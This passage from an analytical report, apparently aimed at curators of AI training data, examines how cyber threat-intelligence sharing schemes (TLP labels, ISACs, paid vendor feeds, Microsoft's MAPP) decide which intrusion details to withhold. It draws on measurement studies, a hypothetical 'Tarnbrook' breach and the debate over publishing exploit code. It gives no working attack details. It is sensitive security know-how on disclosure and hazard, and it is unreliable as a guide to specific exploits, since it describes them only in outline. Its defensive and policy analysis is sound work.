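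- Analysts' reports come out about two weeks after members receive them, once staff have removed everything labelled GREEN or above.
- A feed of CLEAR indicators contains those from open sources and those that no longer turn up in members' active cases.

MS-ISAC has a procedure for lowering old labels, which TLP lacks. The centre lowers an indicator from AMBER when attackers seem to have stopped using it against members. This policy suits human defenders better than it suits a training corpus, which would receive the indicators after they had lost most of their value.

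The two-week delay in publishing analysts' reports hardly matters to a curator, because developers will train the model months later, although two weeks is a long time for a city under attack. The model will lack whatever the staff removed from the public version, however long the curator waits.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) issues both public advisories and confidential warnings. The advisories cover manufacturers' fixes, products that will soon lose support, and dangerous new attack methods seen in notable cases. The warnings carry TLP labels and go to subscribers on three cooperation platforms. One platform connects response teams in public administration, and another connects operators of critical infrastructure with their regulators. The third, the Alliance for Cyber Security, is open to a wider mix of companies, associations and research institutions.

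The BSI's public channel includes dangerous methods of attack, so danger alone evidently doesn't decide which channel the agency uses. Public warnings also reach small firms that belong to none of the platforms. When a public advisory and a confidential warning cover the same attack, a curator can treat the advisory as the agency's judgement of what everyone should know.

### What a large open community added

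Keeping information among members is a drawback only if sharing it more widely would help defenders. Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) examined this in *Helping hands* by tracking the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, which formed early in the pandemic. With more than 4,000 members, it was the largest known volunteer community of its kind at the time. It published a free list of malicious domains that any organisation could block.

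The coalition vetted candidates with VirusTotal, a service that checks files and addresses against many security products. Krebs on Security (2020) reported that in April 2020 the coalition added an item to the list if at least ten of roughly 70 products flagged it, and volunteers checked items by hand if five to nine did.

This kept false alarms low but excluded many of the domains that members submitted. Bouwman and colleagues found that the list mostly combined data the security industry already had. Only 1.4% to 3.6% of it related to COVID-19, and much of the rest was ordinary abuse, such as phishing, for which defenders already had remedies.

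The small COVID-related portion of the list had a much higher share of new domains. Existing abuse-detection systems had already identified 25.1% of the domains in that portion when the coalition listed them, compared with 58.4% of the domains on the whole list.

The coalition added most when it focused on a specific threat that the usual systems had not yet covered. Its size alone helped less, because the vetting rule favoured items that many products already recognised. This somewhat supports FS-ISAC's practice of counting open-source material as a submission only if it relates to a member's own experience.

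The study is weak evidence about training data, though. It concerns domains, which soon go out of date. The comparison shows that the coalition found new domains, but it doesn't show whether the coalition prevented attacks, or what would happen if a community of 4,000 strangers openly exchanged exact requests like the one in the Tarnbrook case.

### Who is inside in late 2026

A sharing centre's membership can change while its labels stay the same. MS-ISAC, for example, once offered its services free to more than 18,500 government bodies. According to the National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026), CISA withdrew $10 million in March 2025, about half the centre's budget. The remaining federal funding ended that September, and the centre began to charge for membership.

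*MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026) reported that MS-ISAC's membership had fallen from 18,574 organisations to 5,618 by mid-June 2026, a loss of about 70%. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies lost their membership as a result. Kentucky decided that membership was not worth the cost. MS-ISAC had only just started to remove thousands of bodies that had neither paid nor cancelled, so more than 5,618 organisations probably had some access for a time.

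A county that left because it couldn't afford membership stopped receiving alerts for a reason unrelated to its trustworthiness or the danger of the alerts. Small bodies can get help with the fees. Cybersecurity Dive counted 1,592 members with annual budgets below $25 million, of which 254 received free or discounted membership. MS-ISAC calls these small bodies "tier one", while FS-ISAC uses Tier 1 for some of the largest firms, so a tier number has to be read together with the name of the centre.

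Who receives MS-ISAC's data may change again. In February 2026 Route Fifty's *'It's not over'* (2026) described plans for MS-ISAC Connect, a free programme that would let any eligible organisation use the data the centre generates, whether or not it paid dues, though MS-ISAC was still working out the details. In July the Federal Emergency Management Agency was still refusing to let governments spend federal cybersecurity grants on membership fees that bundled in services, according to SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026). CIS has since announced, in *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*, that governments can use the grants for membership. By November, NACo reported, sixteen states had memberships covering every level of government in the state.

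The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects private companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share indicators with the federal government or with each other. Without that protection, a company's lawyers might worry that exchanging information with a competitor would look like collusion, or that reporting to the government would lead to a lawsuit.

The Act expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods, most recently until 11 December 2026. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes the deadlock to Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible and wants a provision on free speech in any long-term renewal. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035 in the annual defence bill, as DiMolfetta reported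 in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026).

The uncertainty seems to have had little effect on companies that already share. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a sharing body for companies, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change". But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. If a company in Tarnbrook's position decides not to join a centre, its report never becomes an alert, and the details may stay with the company and its investigators.

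## What vendors sell and what they publish free

The firm that investigated the break-in at Tarnbrook gives its subscribers a longer account of the case than it publishes on its blog. A curator who works from a web crawl will probably see only the blog post. To judge what the corpus loses, the curator would need to know what the firm cut and why.

Outsiders can seldom see what vendors sell, because the vendors' licences forbid subscribers to show the material to third parties, including researchers. For their 2020 study, Bouwman and colleagues gained access when one of them became an intern at an organisation that subscribed to two leading vendors. The intern did the analysis on the premises and gave the rest of the team only aggregate results. The organisation agreed on condition that the team named neither it nor the vendors.

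### What a subscription contains

The intern had access to 7,308 reports and 420,173 indicators from 2013 to 2018. Each vendor divided its intelligence into five to ten subject areas, such as cyberespionage or the financial industry, and the organisation had bought three to five from each. By 2018 a customer of one vendor might receive about 100 reports and 2,500 indicators a month. Some reports analyse a malicious program and others profile a group of attackers. Vendors also send alerts about current events, such as attacks on a particular software flaw.

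The team also interviewed 14 professionals whose employers buy threat intelligence, 11 in the Netherlands and three in Japan. Eight mentioned being able to put questions to the vendor's analysts, a service that never takes the form of a document anyone could crawl. Contracts typically allow about ten questions a year, though one customer had half of an analyst's working time. Seven mentioned a portal, a website where subscribers can search the vendor's past reports and data.

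All 14 customers valued context, an explanation of what an alert or attack means for their own organisation. By contrast, an analyst at a bank said, colleagues at other banks often share only a handful of indicators or a short note because nobody has time for more. Customers also liked small, carefully checked feeds because each false alarm takes up an analyst's time. They worried much less about the attacks a small feed might miss.

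### How much two vendors have in common

Two vendors that follow the same attackers might be expected to list many of the same servers. Bouwman and colleagues tested this in four steps:

1. They took the indicators that a vendor had linked to a named group of attackers, about 60% of the total.
2. They translated the names. Each vendor has its own, so "Deep Panda" in one report may be "APT19" in another. A public list by the security researcher Florian Roth let them match about 30% of all indicators to a common name.
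3. They found 22 groups that both vendors tracked, and for each group they worked out what share of the indicators appeared in both feeds. Two listings of the same indicator counted as a match if they fell within 360 days of each other.
4. They averaged the shares over the 22 groups, separately for each type of indicator.

The vendors had 2.8% of IP addresses, 4.0% of domains and 2.5% of file hashes in common. The highest overlap for any one group was 21.0%, for its IP addresses. A shorter window would have given even less overlap. But errors in Roth's list could have made the overlap look too small, because two vendors will have few indicators in common if they are describing different groups.

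The team then compared all the indicators in each feed over about five months of 2018, including those not linked to a named group. The two vendors had 44 indicators in common, which was 13.0% of the smaller feed and 1.3% of the larger. Four free feeds, which contained 187,996 entries in October of that year, had three indicators in common with one vendor and ten with the other, less than 1% of either vendor's indicators.

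The comparison with free feeds is of limited use to a curator because the free feeds were lists of IP addresses, while a training corpus is mostly prose. Only AlienVault's feed let users extract indicators from blogs and reports, so it is the only one that can be used to test, even indirectly, whether paid indicators appear in public writing.

When both vendors listed the same indicator, the later listing came more than a month after the earlier one on average, based on only 44 cases. One vendor was first in 16 of them, by an average of 45 days, and the other was first in the remaining 28. The free feeds and the vendors had too few indicators in common to establish which were faster.

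### Newer measurements

These data end in 2018, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between paid feeds. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) covers only free sources and takes its figures for paid ones from the 2020 study. It treats the overlap of 2.5% to 4.0% as a sign that paid feeds would add little to free ones. But low overlap suggests the opposite, since most of the indicators in a second feed would be new. The new indicators may still be of little use if they arrive too late.

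Bouwman, Ethembabaoglu and colleagues examined that problem in *Can IOCs Impose Cost?* (2025). They studied the feeds of two leading vendors, again unnamed, from September 2023 to September 2024. One feed contained 12 million indicators and the other 224 million. A partner organisation searched for these indicators in a year of stored traffic records from government networks. This showed whether a listed server or file had appeared on those networks before the vendor published it as well as after.

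About 248,000 indicators appeared in these networks within 50 days of their publication. Of these, 81% last appeared before the vendor listed them. Activity involving one vendor's indicators peaked around 30 days before publication. That vendor supplied nearly all the indicators that appeared, so the result is weak evidence about the other vendor. The researchers also couldn't check which appearances were real attacks, and attackers who had left these networks may still have been using the same servers against someone else.

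Free reports are easier to study. *The CTI Echo Chamber* (Suarez-Roman, Marciori et al., 2026) covers 13,308 of them, published over two decades, mostly by security companies but also by government agencies and news sites. The researchers used a language model to extract what each report contained, then compared what each pair of publishers had reported about the attackers both had covered. They counted the facts about targets, motives and techniques that both had reported and divided by the number that either had reported. The average was 23.4% among the 30 most prolific publishers, and it fell below 10% when the researchers included indicators.

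Free reports are fragmented in much the same way as paid feeds. For the 100 attackers who appeared most often, the best single publisher typically supplied less than 30% of the publicly available facts, and collecting nearly all of them took more than 14 publishers. A curator who admits only a few famous companies' blogs will leave out much that others have published free.

### What the free version leaves out

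Most vendors choose a small fraction of their reports to publish as marketing. According to Bouwman and colleagues, these are the same reports that paying customers receive, without the accompanying sets of indicators.

Suarez-Roman and colleagues found at least one indicator in 66.8% of public reports, so vendors don't remove them all. Paid and public reports differ more in how many indicators they contain. The paid material in the 2020 study averaged about 57 indicators per report, while the public collection had about eight distinct ones per report. This comparison is rough, because the two teams counted differently and the public collection includes news articles. But it is consistent with vendors publishing a few examples for everyone and supplying the full machine-readable set to subscribers.

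Leaving the full set of addresses and hashes out of a training corpus matters less than leaving out the prose in the free version. A model that had memorised a list of old addresses and hashes would be almost useless to an attacker. The prose explains how the attackers worked, which may remain useful for years.

Only 15.9% of the public reports listed techniques from ATT&CK, a widely used public catalogue that gives each technique a number. The other reports may still describe techniques in ordinary sentences, and a curator who selected reports by searching for ATT&CK numbers would miss many of those descriptions.

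The larger loss is the reports that vendors never publish. Check Point Research, the research arm of an Israeli security company, wrote in its post *2025* (2026) that "a large portion of what we uncover remains in the shadows". It uses this material to improve its products and to connect incidents. The company didn't say how large the portion was, and the statement introduces a promotional post that summarises about twenty cases from the year, some of which the company had already written about.

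One of those summaries reproduces the full command line from a malicious shortcut file, so a company that keeps much of its work private will still publish quite exact attack details when it chooses to publicize a case. Nothing in the post suggests that the other cases stay private because they are more dangerous.

Paid reports also contain material that was already public. Bouwman and colleagues found that vendors often drew on the work of independent researchers, and sometimes pasted in screenshots of the tweets that had first described an attack. The vendors added a fuller account of the context, consequences and possible defences. A corpus without the paid report might therefore still include the researcher's posts describing the attack, but lack some of the advice on how to stop it.

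### Why vendors vet their customers

Vendors vet customers to keep attackers from finding their own servers in a feed and moving before other customers have blocked them. According to Bouwman and colleagues, vetting also protects the product's exclusivity. They quote Vincenzo Iozzo of the security company CrowdStrike, who said that after an attacker is detected on a single machine, "all of your offensive infrastructure has to be scrapped".

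Vetting can only delay this discovery. In the 2025 study, Bouwman and colleagues treated the day an indicator entered a paid feed as the first day the attacker could learn of it. They also noted that attackers can already monitor such feeds for signs of their own infrastructure. For most of the indicators that turned up in the government networks, the attackers had apparently gone by then, so keeping the indicators secret had little remaining value.

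However, half of 92 recently registered domains were still appearing in the traffic 28 days or more after publication. An attacker who learned that one of these domains was listed could have switched to a new one and escaped detection. Keeping a listing secret matters for weeks or perhaps months, so training a model on the list a year later will hardly ever warn an attacker of anything.

Vetting also applies to the customer rather than the content. A bank that passes the check receives the whole subscription, including material that would be harmless on a public website, such as profiles of well-known groups. A curator can conclude from the vetting that the vendor wanted to keep attackers from becoming customers, but not that any particular page would help an attacker.

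### Which cases a vendor chooses to publish

If free reports are advertising, vendors presumably choose cases that make good advertising. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2021) looked for the effects of that choice in *A tale of two cybers*, expecting companies to favour attacks with an unusual method, a prominent victim or a notorious attacker. An attack on a small human-rights group often has none of these. Such groups are also unlikely customers because they can rarely afford expensive security services.

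"A Tale of Two Cybers" draws on all the public reports its researchers could find on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018: 629 from companies and 71 from independent research centres. Of the company reports, 82 (13%) discussed a threat to civil society, which includes activists, journalists and charities. Only 22 of those made it their main subject, while 30 gave it limited analysis and 30 mentioned it in passing. Eight company reports tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets, and two of these mentioned civil society.

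Many of the independent reports come from Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that Deibert directs and that specialises in attacks on civil society. Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that these reports have their own bias, but use them to show that companies left out attacks they could have reported, for example in Mexico and Ethiopia.

Their case studies show more about how the selection works. One covers APT28, a group that American prosecutors have tied to Russian military intelligence. Civil society made up 21% of the targets in one of its phishing campaigns and 36% in another. Of 57 company reports on the group, 15 mentioned civil society and two gave it priority. Fifteen of 57 is 26%, about the same as civil society's share of the targets, so that figure is weaker evidence of neglect than it may seem. Even so, a fair record would probably have included more than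 15 mentions, because a report on a campaign in which a fifth of the targets were activists and journalists could be expected to mention them.

In a second case, five company reports described Tropic Trooper, a group that Citizen Lab had found attacking Tibetan activists. None of the five mentioned civil society, but the list of indicators at the end of one included a domain whose name referred to Tibetan news. Anyone who read just the prose would have concluded that the group attacked only governments and companies. Text filters like those used for FineWeb tend to remove such lists, so a model trained on the filtered page might receive only the incomplete account.

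### Civil society in paid and free reports

The paid reports seem to give a different picture. Bouwman and colleagues found that civil society was the third most covered sector, after government and military bodies and financial services. They were surprised, because few such organisations could pay for the reports. One possible explanation is that vendors investigate these attacks for governments and other paying customers, then choose different cases for publication. But the two teams measured different things:

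| | Bouwman and colleagues | Maschmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Paid intelligence from two vendors, in subject areas one customer had chosen | 629 free reports from companies across the industry |
| Period | 2013 to 2018 | 2009 to 2018 |
| How they identified civil society | From the vendors' own labels, 179 in all, which they grouped into 16 sectors | By reading each report and coding its contents |
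| Who counted | Charities, campaign groups and international organisations | Civil society groups, and individuals such as journalists and dissidents |
| Result | Third of 16 sectors | 13% of reports |

The two results may not conflict. One is a rank and the other a share, and with 16 sectors, one with 13% of the total could easily come third. The paid figure may also partly reflect the customer's choice of subject areas, since a subscription to reports on espionage will include more attacks on campaign groups than one to reports on bank fraud. Including international organisations probably raises the figure too, because they are attractive targets for spies and some have large security budgets.

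It is also unclear what the paid ranking counts. Bouwman and colleagues describe it in one place as a distribution of indicators and elsewhere as a summary of what the reports cover. If it counts indicators, one report on a campaign against charities could count as much as dozens of others if it listed enough of them.

To settle the question, someone would have to compare the victims in the paid reports that a single vendor later published with the victims in those it didn't. Neither team did this, and Maschmeyer and colleagues say that their data don't allow conclusions about cause. Commercial selection is still a plausible explanation for what they found, and the Tropic Trooper reports are hard to explain without some of it. How much it contributes to the difference between paid and free reports is unknown.

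### Reports about Western attackers

Politics also affects what vendors publish. Maschmeyer and colleagues found that when companies attributed an attack on civil society to a state, they named China, Russia or Iran in 88% of cases. Independent researchers more often named other governments, including those of Ethiopia and Mexico. Companies may name China, Russia and Iran so often partly because all three do run large hacking operations.

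Yoffe, Matania and Sommer (2025), in *The rise of responsible behavior*, studied reports from 2010 to 2022 and found a marked decline in how often and in how much detail Western security companies wrote about Western attackers. In their account, companies first published whatever was good for business and later began to weigh national security. Yoffe, in *Politics and Company norms in the Global Cyber Arena*, adds that companies now also consider human rights.

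An oil company's threat-intelligence lead made a similar point about paid services, telling Bouwman and colleagues that "a US-based provider will never report on US spying activities." This is one customer's opinion, but it suggests that a subscription wouldn't necessarily fill the gap. A curator could instead look for reports from companies and research groups in other countries.

Suarez-Roman and colleagues say their results differ from this decline, because the number of reports they collected grew quickly until 2021. But they counted reports on attackers of every origin, and that total can grow while the small number about Western attackers shrinks, so both findings may be right. Their collection also consists mainly of commercial reports from Western countries, and it is a poor guide to the last few years because their sources thin out after 2022.

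Vendors' choices about what to publish free affect a training corpus differently from handling labels, because they skew which attackers and victims it covers. A corpus of free reports will contain a lot about Russian and Chinese operations against governments and banks, but little about American operations or attacks on small charities. The missing techniques may be no more dangerous than the ones included, but a defender at a charity would get worse help from a model trained on that corpus.

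### What a price says about hazard

The way vendors set prices doesn't suggest that expensive information is too dangerous to give away. Bouwman and colleagues collected 38 prices from public price lists and vendors' quotes. The six-figure fees went to vendors that produced their own intelligence. Another group charged $30,000 to $100,000, mainly for a platform for combining and analysing intelligence from elsewhere, much of it free. These customers pay for convenience, and the same indicators may be available to anyone on the web.

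The expensive vendors set their prices largely according to the buyer. Some charge for each analyst who uses the portal, and an analyst at a major bank said that fees mostly reflect the customer's size. One interviewee's employer negotiated an asking price down by a factor of ten, so the price presumably doesn't indicate how dangerous the reports are.

Price isn't a reliable guide to quality either. Nobody has a complete list of what attackers are doing, so customers can't easily tell how much a vendor misses, and the vendor may not know either. Bouwman and colleagues compare this to an economic argument about the used-car market, where buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones. Such buyers tend to choose a well-known name, and a high price can help a vendor look like a market leader.

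Knowing whether a report is sold helps a curator judge whether a copy was shared with permission. Because of the licence, a copy of a paid report on an unrelated website was probably posted without the vendor's consent, which is a reason to exclude it whatever it contains. A report on the vendor's own public blog was meant to be public, though there may be other reasons to exclude it.

Analysts may also write more freely in reports sold only to vetted customers. An analyst who expects a few hundred vetted readers can include details that would be reckless to publish on a blog. A paid report is therefore somewhat more likely than a free one to contain a hazardous passage, though the price doesn't show whether it contains one or where.

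The investigators' firm sells a report on the Tarnbrook case. It could contain the attackers' old server addresses, instructions for finding the same intrusion in a company's logs, and, for clients that need it, the exact request that opens the gateway. Only the request would help an attacker much, but those clients would get all three for the same fee.

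## Which intrusion details practitioners hold back, and why

A label or a subscription usually restricts a whole document, even though only parts of it need to be secret. Sorting the withheld details by type shows more clearly what the restrictions protect. Practitioners plausibly hold back mainly what would hurt victims, expose sources or disrupt current operations, and publish most general knowledge of how attackers work. If so, a curator who follows the tiers will keep a lot of private information out of a corpus but do little to stop a model from learning attack techniques.

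New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives an example for each TLP label:

| Label | The NCSC's example | What the restriction seems to protect |
|---|---|---|
| RED | A serious, undisclosed breach at a large organisation, which the NCSC discusses in a meeting with members of its security team | The victim, and the people whose privacy is at risk |
| AMBER+STRICT | A report on countering a newly disclosed vulnerability, emailed to the one nationally significant organisation likely to have it | The organisation, because the report shows where it is weak |
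| AMBER | A report on countering new malware aimed at one sector, emailed to institutions in that sector | Probably the defenders' head start |
| GREEN | An advisory on countering a recently disclosed vulnerability, emailed to organisations that may have it | Nothing obvious |
| CLEAR | Advice on working securely away from the office | Nothing |

The AMBER+STRICT and GREEN examples both contain advice about a flaw that is already public. They differ mainly in how many organisations are likely to have the flaw. None of the five examples contains instructions for an attack, which fits the hypothesis. But these are teaching examples from one agency, so they are weak evidence of what circulates under each label.

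### Victims and sources

Practitioners can usually leave out a victim's name without losing much. MITRE, the American nonprofit that maintains the ATT&CK catalogue of techniques, writes in the catalogue's design paper that the vast majority of incidents never become public, but that the techniques used in them can often "be separated from potentially sensitive or damaging information" (MITRE, 2020).

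Practitioners have reason to withhold a victim's name until the victim goes public, which may never happen. Facts about the victim's defences stop being sensitive sooner. Tarnbrook's decoy account, for example, is sensitive only until the company replaces it.

Investigators also hide how they know something. Suppose the company that rents a server to Tarnbrook's attackers lets investigators watch it. If the investigators published a description of the files on that server, the attackers would realise that somebody had looked inside. Investigators have reason to keep their access secret for as long as it lasts, and longer if they hope to use the same method against another group.

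A 2025 case shows how publishing details of an investigation can help attackers avoid detection. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Hackers Exploit Threat Intel Platforms For Phishing* reported that North Korea-aligned attackers registered several accounts with Validin, which sells data about internet infrastructure. They did so within hours of a blog post about activity linked to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. They used Gmail addresses already associated with their operations, and Validin quickly blocked them. Anyone in the group who read about this learned not to reuse known addresses.

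### Detection methods

A hunting query is a search of logs or internet scans for traces of attackers. Suppose Tarnbrook's attackers set up all their servers with the same unusual software setting. A query for that setting could find their next server before they used it, whereas a list of addresses contains only servers somebody has already found. If the attackers learned that the setting exposed them, they could change it, and the query would stop working for everyone. A good query can therefore stay useful, and sensitive, for much longer than an address.

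Silent Push, a company that tracks attackers' infrastructure, restricts some of its work partly because attackers may be able to read what is public. According to its *TLP Reports*, the company's AMBER reports contain intelligence and hunting techniques "deemed too sensitive for the public sphere". Customers have to log in to see the full text, though their software can fetch each report's title, description and tags.

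The label also marks a subscription product. Silent Push's *TLP Amber reports* (2024) says the reports are part of an Enterprise subscription and include steps for security teams to take in the company's own platform. A reader without a subscription couldn't follow those steps anyway.

Some practitioners think secrecy about detection does more harm than good. David McGuire runs SpecterOps, which tests its clients' defences by attacking them with permission. In *A Push Toward Transparency*, McGuire (2018) argues that hoarding defensive methods leaves defenders to fight "as isolated teams". His company publishes detection tools and adds defensive advice to its research on attacks.

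### Servers still in use

Defenders keep the addresses of attackers' live servers secret because attackers who see them listed can move, which is also why vendors vet their customers. Milenkoski, Madabushi and Kinion found in *Contagious Interview* that the North Korean attackers monitored Validin, VirusTotal and Maltrail, a free tool for detecting malicious traffic, to see whether anyone had exposed their infrastructure. The attackers knew that defenders could detect their servers but made only limited changes, so withholding an address from them would probably have protected less than the usual argument suggests.

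The argument for secrecy also weakens when attackers are breaking into many organisations at once. In July 2025 attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. Microsoft warned the public on 19 July, and within days it published indicators, detection advice and hunting queries in *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025). Any company that ran its own SharePoint server might already have been breached, and Microsoft couldn't have reached all those companies through a closed group.

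Whether practitioners hold back a detail therefore depends on the stage of the attack as well as the type of detail. An address that investigators keep secret while they watch one intrusion may be on a public blog a week later because the attackers have since attacked hundreds of victims.

### How makers release details of a flaw

Software flaws are a harder case for the hypothesis, because the people most at risk are usually strangers who have not installed a fix. Most makers and researchers follow some form of coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which releases the details in stages:

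1. The person who finds the flaw tells the software's maker privately.
2. The maker writes and tests a fix.
3. Some makers give selected security companies advance notice, so that antivirus programs and firewalls can block attacks from the first day.
4. The maker releases the fix with a short public description.
5. The finder, or somebody else, may publish a full technical account. It sometimes includes proof-of-concept code, a small program that demonstrates the flaw.

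Releasing the fix reveals information about the flaw, since a skilled person can compare the old and new software to see what changed. From then on, attackers try to work out the flaw before owners install the fix.

The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives security companies advance notice of Microsoft's monthly fixes. To join, a company has to sign a non-disclosure agreement and sell products or services that protect Microsoft's customers, and it may not make attack tools. It must also tell Microsoft about any duty to report vulnerabilities to others. Microsoft sends members technical details and indicators, and occasionally proof-of-concept code, according to their tier:

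| Tier | Notice before the monthly release | Intended members |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Companies whose governments or other rules oblige them to report vulnerabilities |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Companies without such a duty |
| ANS (Advance Notification Service) | 5 days | Experienced members that share threat data and deploy protections effectively |
| Validate | By invitation | Highly trusted members that help test Microsoft's guidance |

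FS-ISAC's levels depend mainly on a firm's size and type, while MAPP's depend on how well Microsoft expects a company to use the information and whether the company might have to pass it on. MAPP members at the Entry level receive only general information, without proof-of-concept code.

Microsoft also has a programme for incident responders who don't qualify for MAPP. It gives them a list of malicious web addresses and the hashes of Microsoft's own legitimate files, but no early details of flaws. Microsoft evidently considers indicators safer to share widely than details of a flaw it hasn't fixed.

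### The SharePoint attacks and the suspected leak

The SharePoint attacks led Microsoft to restrict some partners' access to its early warnings. Satter reports in *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* (Reuters) that Microsoft told MAPP members about the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July 2025. Microsoft first saw attempts to exploit them on 7 July, the day before it released fixes.

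The attackers broke into more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, according to *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal. Microsoft blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for at least some of the attacks, and Beijing denied involvement.

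Several experts suspected that a MAPP member had leaked the details. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from researchers and reports them to the products' makers, told The Register that "a leak happened here somewhere". Slashdot's *Did a Vendor's Leak Help Attackers Exploit Microsoft's SharePoint Servers?* quotes him as saying that the attackers' method also got around the fixes Microsoft released the next day.

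The timing makes a leak plausible, but the attackers could have found the flaws independently. If the information did come from MAPP, it may well have come from one of the earlier notices, since a member that first heard on 7 July would have had only hours to pass it on. Microsoft investigated but did not publish its findings, and its spokesperson, David Cuddy, spoke of "multiple working theories on the cause".

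Claims Journal reported that Microsoft had already accused a Chinese member of breaking its non-disclosure agreement in 2012, and suspected at least two others of leaking details of flaws in its Exchange email software in 2021. A Chinese law from 2021 requires companies and researchers to tell the government within 48 hours about any vulnerability they identify. Obeying that law could therefore lead a member to share information with the government against Microsoft's wishes.

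In July 2025 Microsoft stopped sending proof-of-concept code to members in countries with such laws. Cuddy said they would instead receive "a more general written description" at the same time as the fix. Microsoft has since given them a little more time, and the Entry tier now allows six hours. It still lists Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Baidu, among its partners.

Microsoft made much the same distinction as Tarnbrook, which released its warning about the gateway but withheld the exact request. MAPP's advance notice lasts days, but exploit code stays dangerous until owners install the fix, and some never do. So a curator can't assume that such code is harmless just because the maker fixed the flaw a year ago.

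### A weakness that takes years to repair

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found flaws in cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so a monthly patch can't repair them, and the affected methods have to be replaced with newer ones that rely on different mathematics. The companies had planned to spend several years making this change in their own systems but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

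They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They consulted the American government closely on what to disclose and when.

This case counts against the hypothesis. The companies are withholding the findings because they could work against a great many systems. The findings are general and don't involve a victim, an informant or an ongoing investigation. The secrecy may also have to last much longer than MAPP's, because many organisations will take years to change their systems.

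Still, the companies see secrecy as a way to gain time. They agree with the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

### General technique and the ATT&CK catalogue

The best evidence that general technique is mostly public comes from ATT&CK, a catalogue MITRE started in 2013 for a research project on detecting attackers already inside a network. MITRE names public threat intelligence and incident reports as the catalogue's main source in its *Frequently Asked Questions*: "We take what's available in the public and distill out common TTPs" (tactics, techniques and procedures).

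MITRE says in its ATT&CK design paper that the catalogue draws largely on publicly reported incidents, and it lists blogs, conference talks, social media and open-source code among the sources. Defenders around the world use ATT&CK to plan and test their defences, so the public record must contain enough about techniques to be useful.

MITRE compiles its catalogue of attacker techniques mainly from public reports, so the catalogue can't show how many techniques remain private. MITRE also accepts contributions based on unreported incidents, which it treats as circumstantial evidence that attackers use a technique. Defenders can therefore publish a method without naming the victim, but nobody knows how often they withhold one.

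ATT&CK is also deliberately general. MITRE places it between broad models of an attack, which give little detail about individual actions, and databases of exploits, which often include code. Copying passwords from memory, as Tarnbrook's attackers did, is an ATT&CK technique, and the catalogue gives short examples of how particular groups have done it, which MITRE calls procedures. The exact request that opens one maker's gateway is much more specific. The public sourcing of ATT&CK is therefore good evidence about descriptions of techniques but provides little evidence about working code.

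### The dispute over new techniques and tools

MITRE also adds techniques that researchers have published but attackers may not have used yet, because "new TTPs often get used in the wild quickly". Security professionals have argued for years about whether researchers should publish such work.

McGuire favours publishing research on attack techniques. SpecterOps often releases its own as soon as it is complete, except for vulnerabilities that need coordinated disclosure. His main example is PowerShell, a scripting language built into Windows. In 2015 members of his team released Empire, a free tool that showed what an attacker could do with PowerShell after breaking in. McGuire credits this and similar projects with helping Microsoft decide which protections to add, and says attackers then found PowerShell less attractive.

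Outflank, a company that attacks its clients' systems with their permission, supports part of this account. It wrote in 2021 that any mature security team could stop attacks based on PowerShell. But neither company shows how much of the improvement came from published tools and how much from defenders' experience of real attacks.

Andrew Thompson of the security company Mandiant argued that the unrestricted release of attack tools has "no viable justification". The quotation comes from a reply, *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* (2019), which said Thompson offered few real solutions and compared the dispute to older ones about export controls on encryption. TechRadar's *Security community tools help intruders* agreed with Thompson on the economics, arguing that intruders once had to pay to develop their own tools and that researchers remove that cost by publishing theirs.

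After finding its own published work in reports on break-ins by criminals and states, Outflank chose to keep back what it calls "mayhem-level like tools" and sell them to other testing teams it has vetted. It still gives conference talks and releases less dangerous code. Someone who attends a talk may learn how a technique works without receiving a program that carries it out.

A newer argument for holding back details concerns AI training. In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, Patrick Fussell, who leads IBM's team of authorised attackers, argues that defenders used to have some time after a technique was published, because a less experienced attacker had to study it, build a test system and fix mistakes before using it. A model trained on the published description can now help with much of that work.

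Fussell expects the most advanced work to move into invitation-only groups, and sees early signs of this in conference talks that describe a technique but omit the full code. He expects the basic material people learn from to stay public. This is one practitioner's forecast and he gives no figures, but it fits what Outflank was already doing in 2021. If he is right, older posts will be a poor guide to what researchers would choose to publish now.

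Douglas McKee of the security company Rapid7 argues the opposite in SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*. He says capable attackers will write their own exploits, so secrecy mainly deprives defenders, who can use AI to turn published code into detection rules within seconds. But a detection rule helps only those who install it in time, and his opening example shows how little time they may have. In December 2025, attackers used public proof-of-concept code for a flaw called React2Shell to target more than 50 organisations within hours.

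The hypothesis holds up best for established techniques, which practitioners describe freely in blogs, talks and ATT&CK. It fits new techniques less well, and tools and exploit code worst of all. Practitioners withhold some tools and code because they would work against other targets, but other practitioners publish working exploits on the open web. A curator who relied only on the tiers would admit those exploits because they are public.

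### Where commercial motives hide the reason

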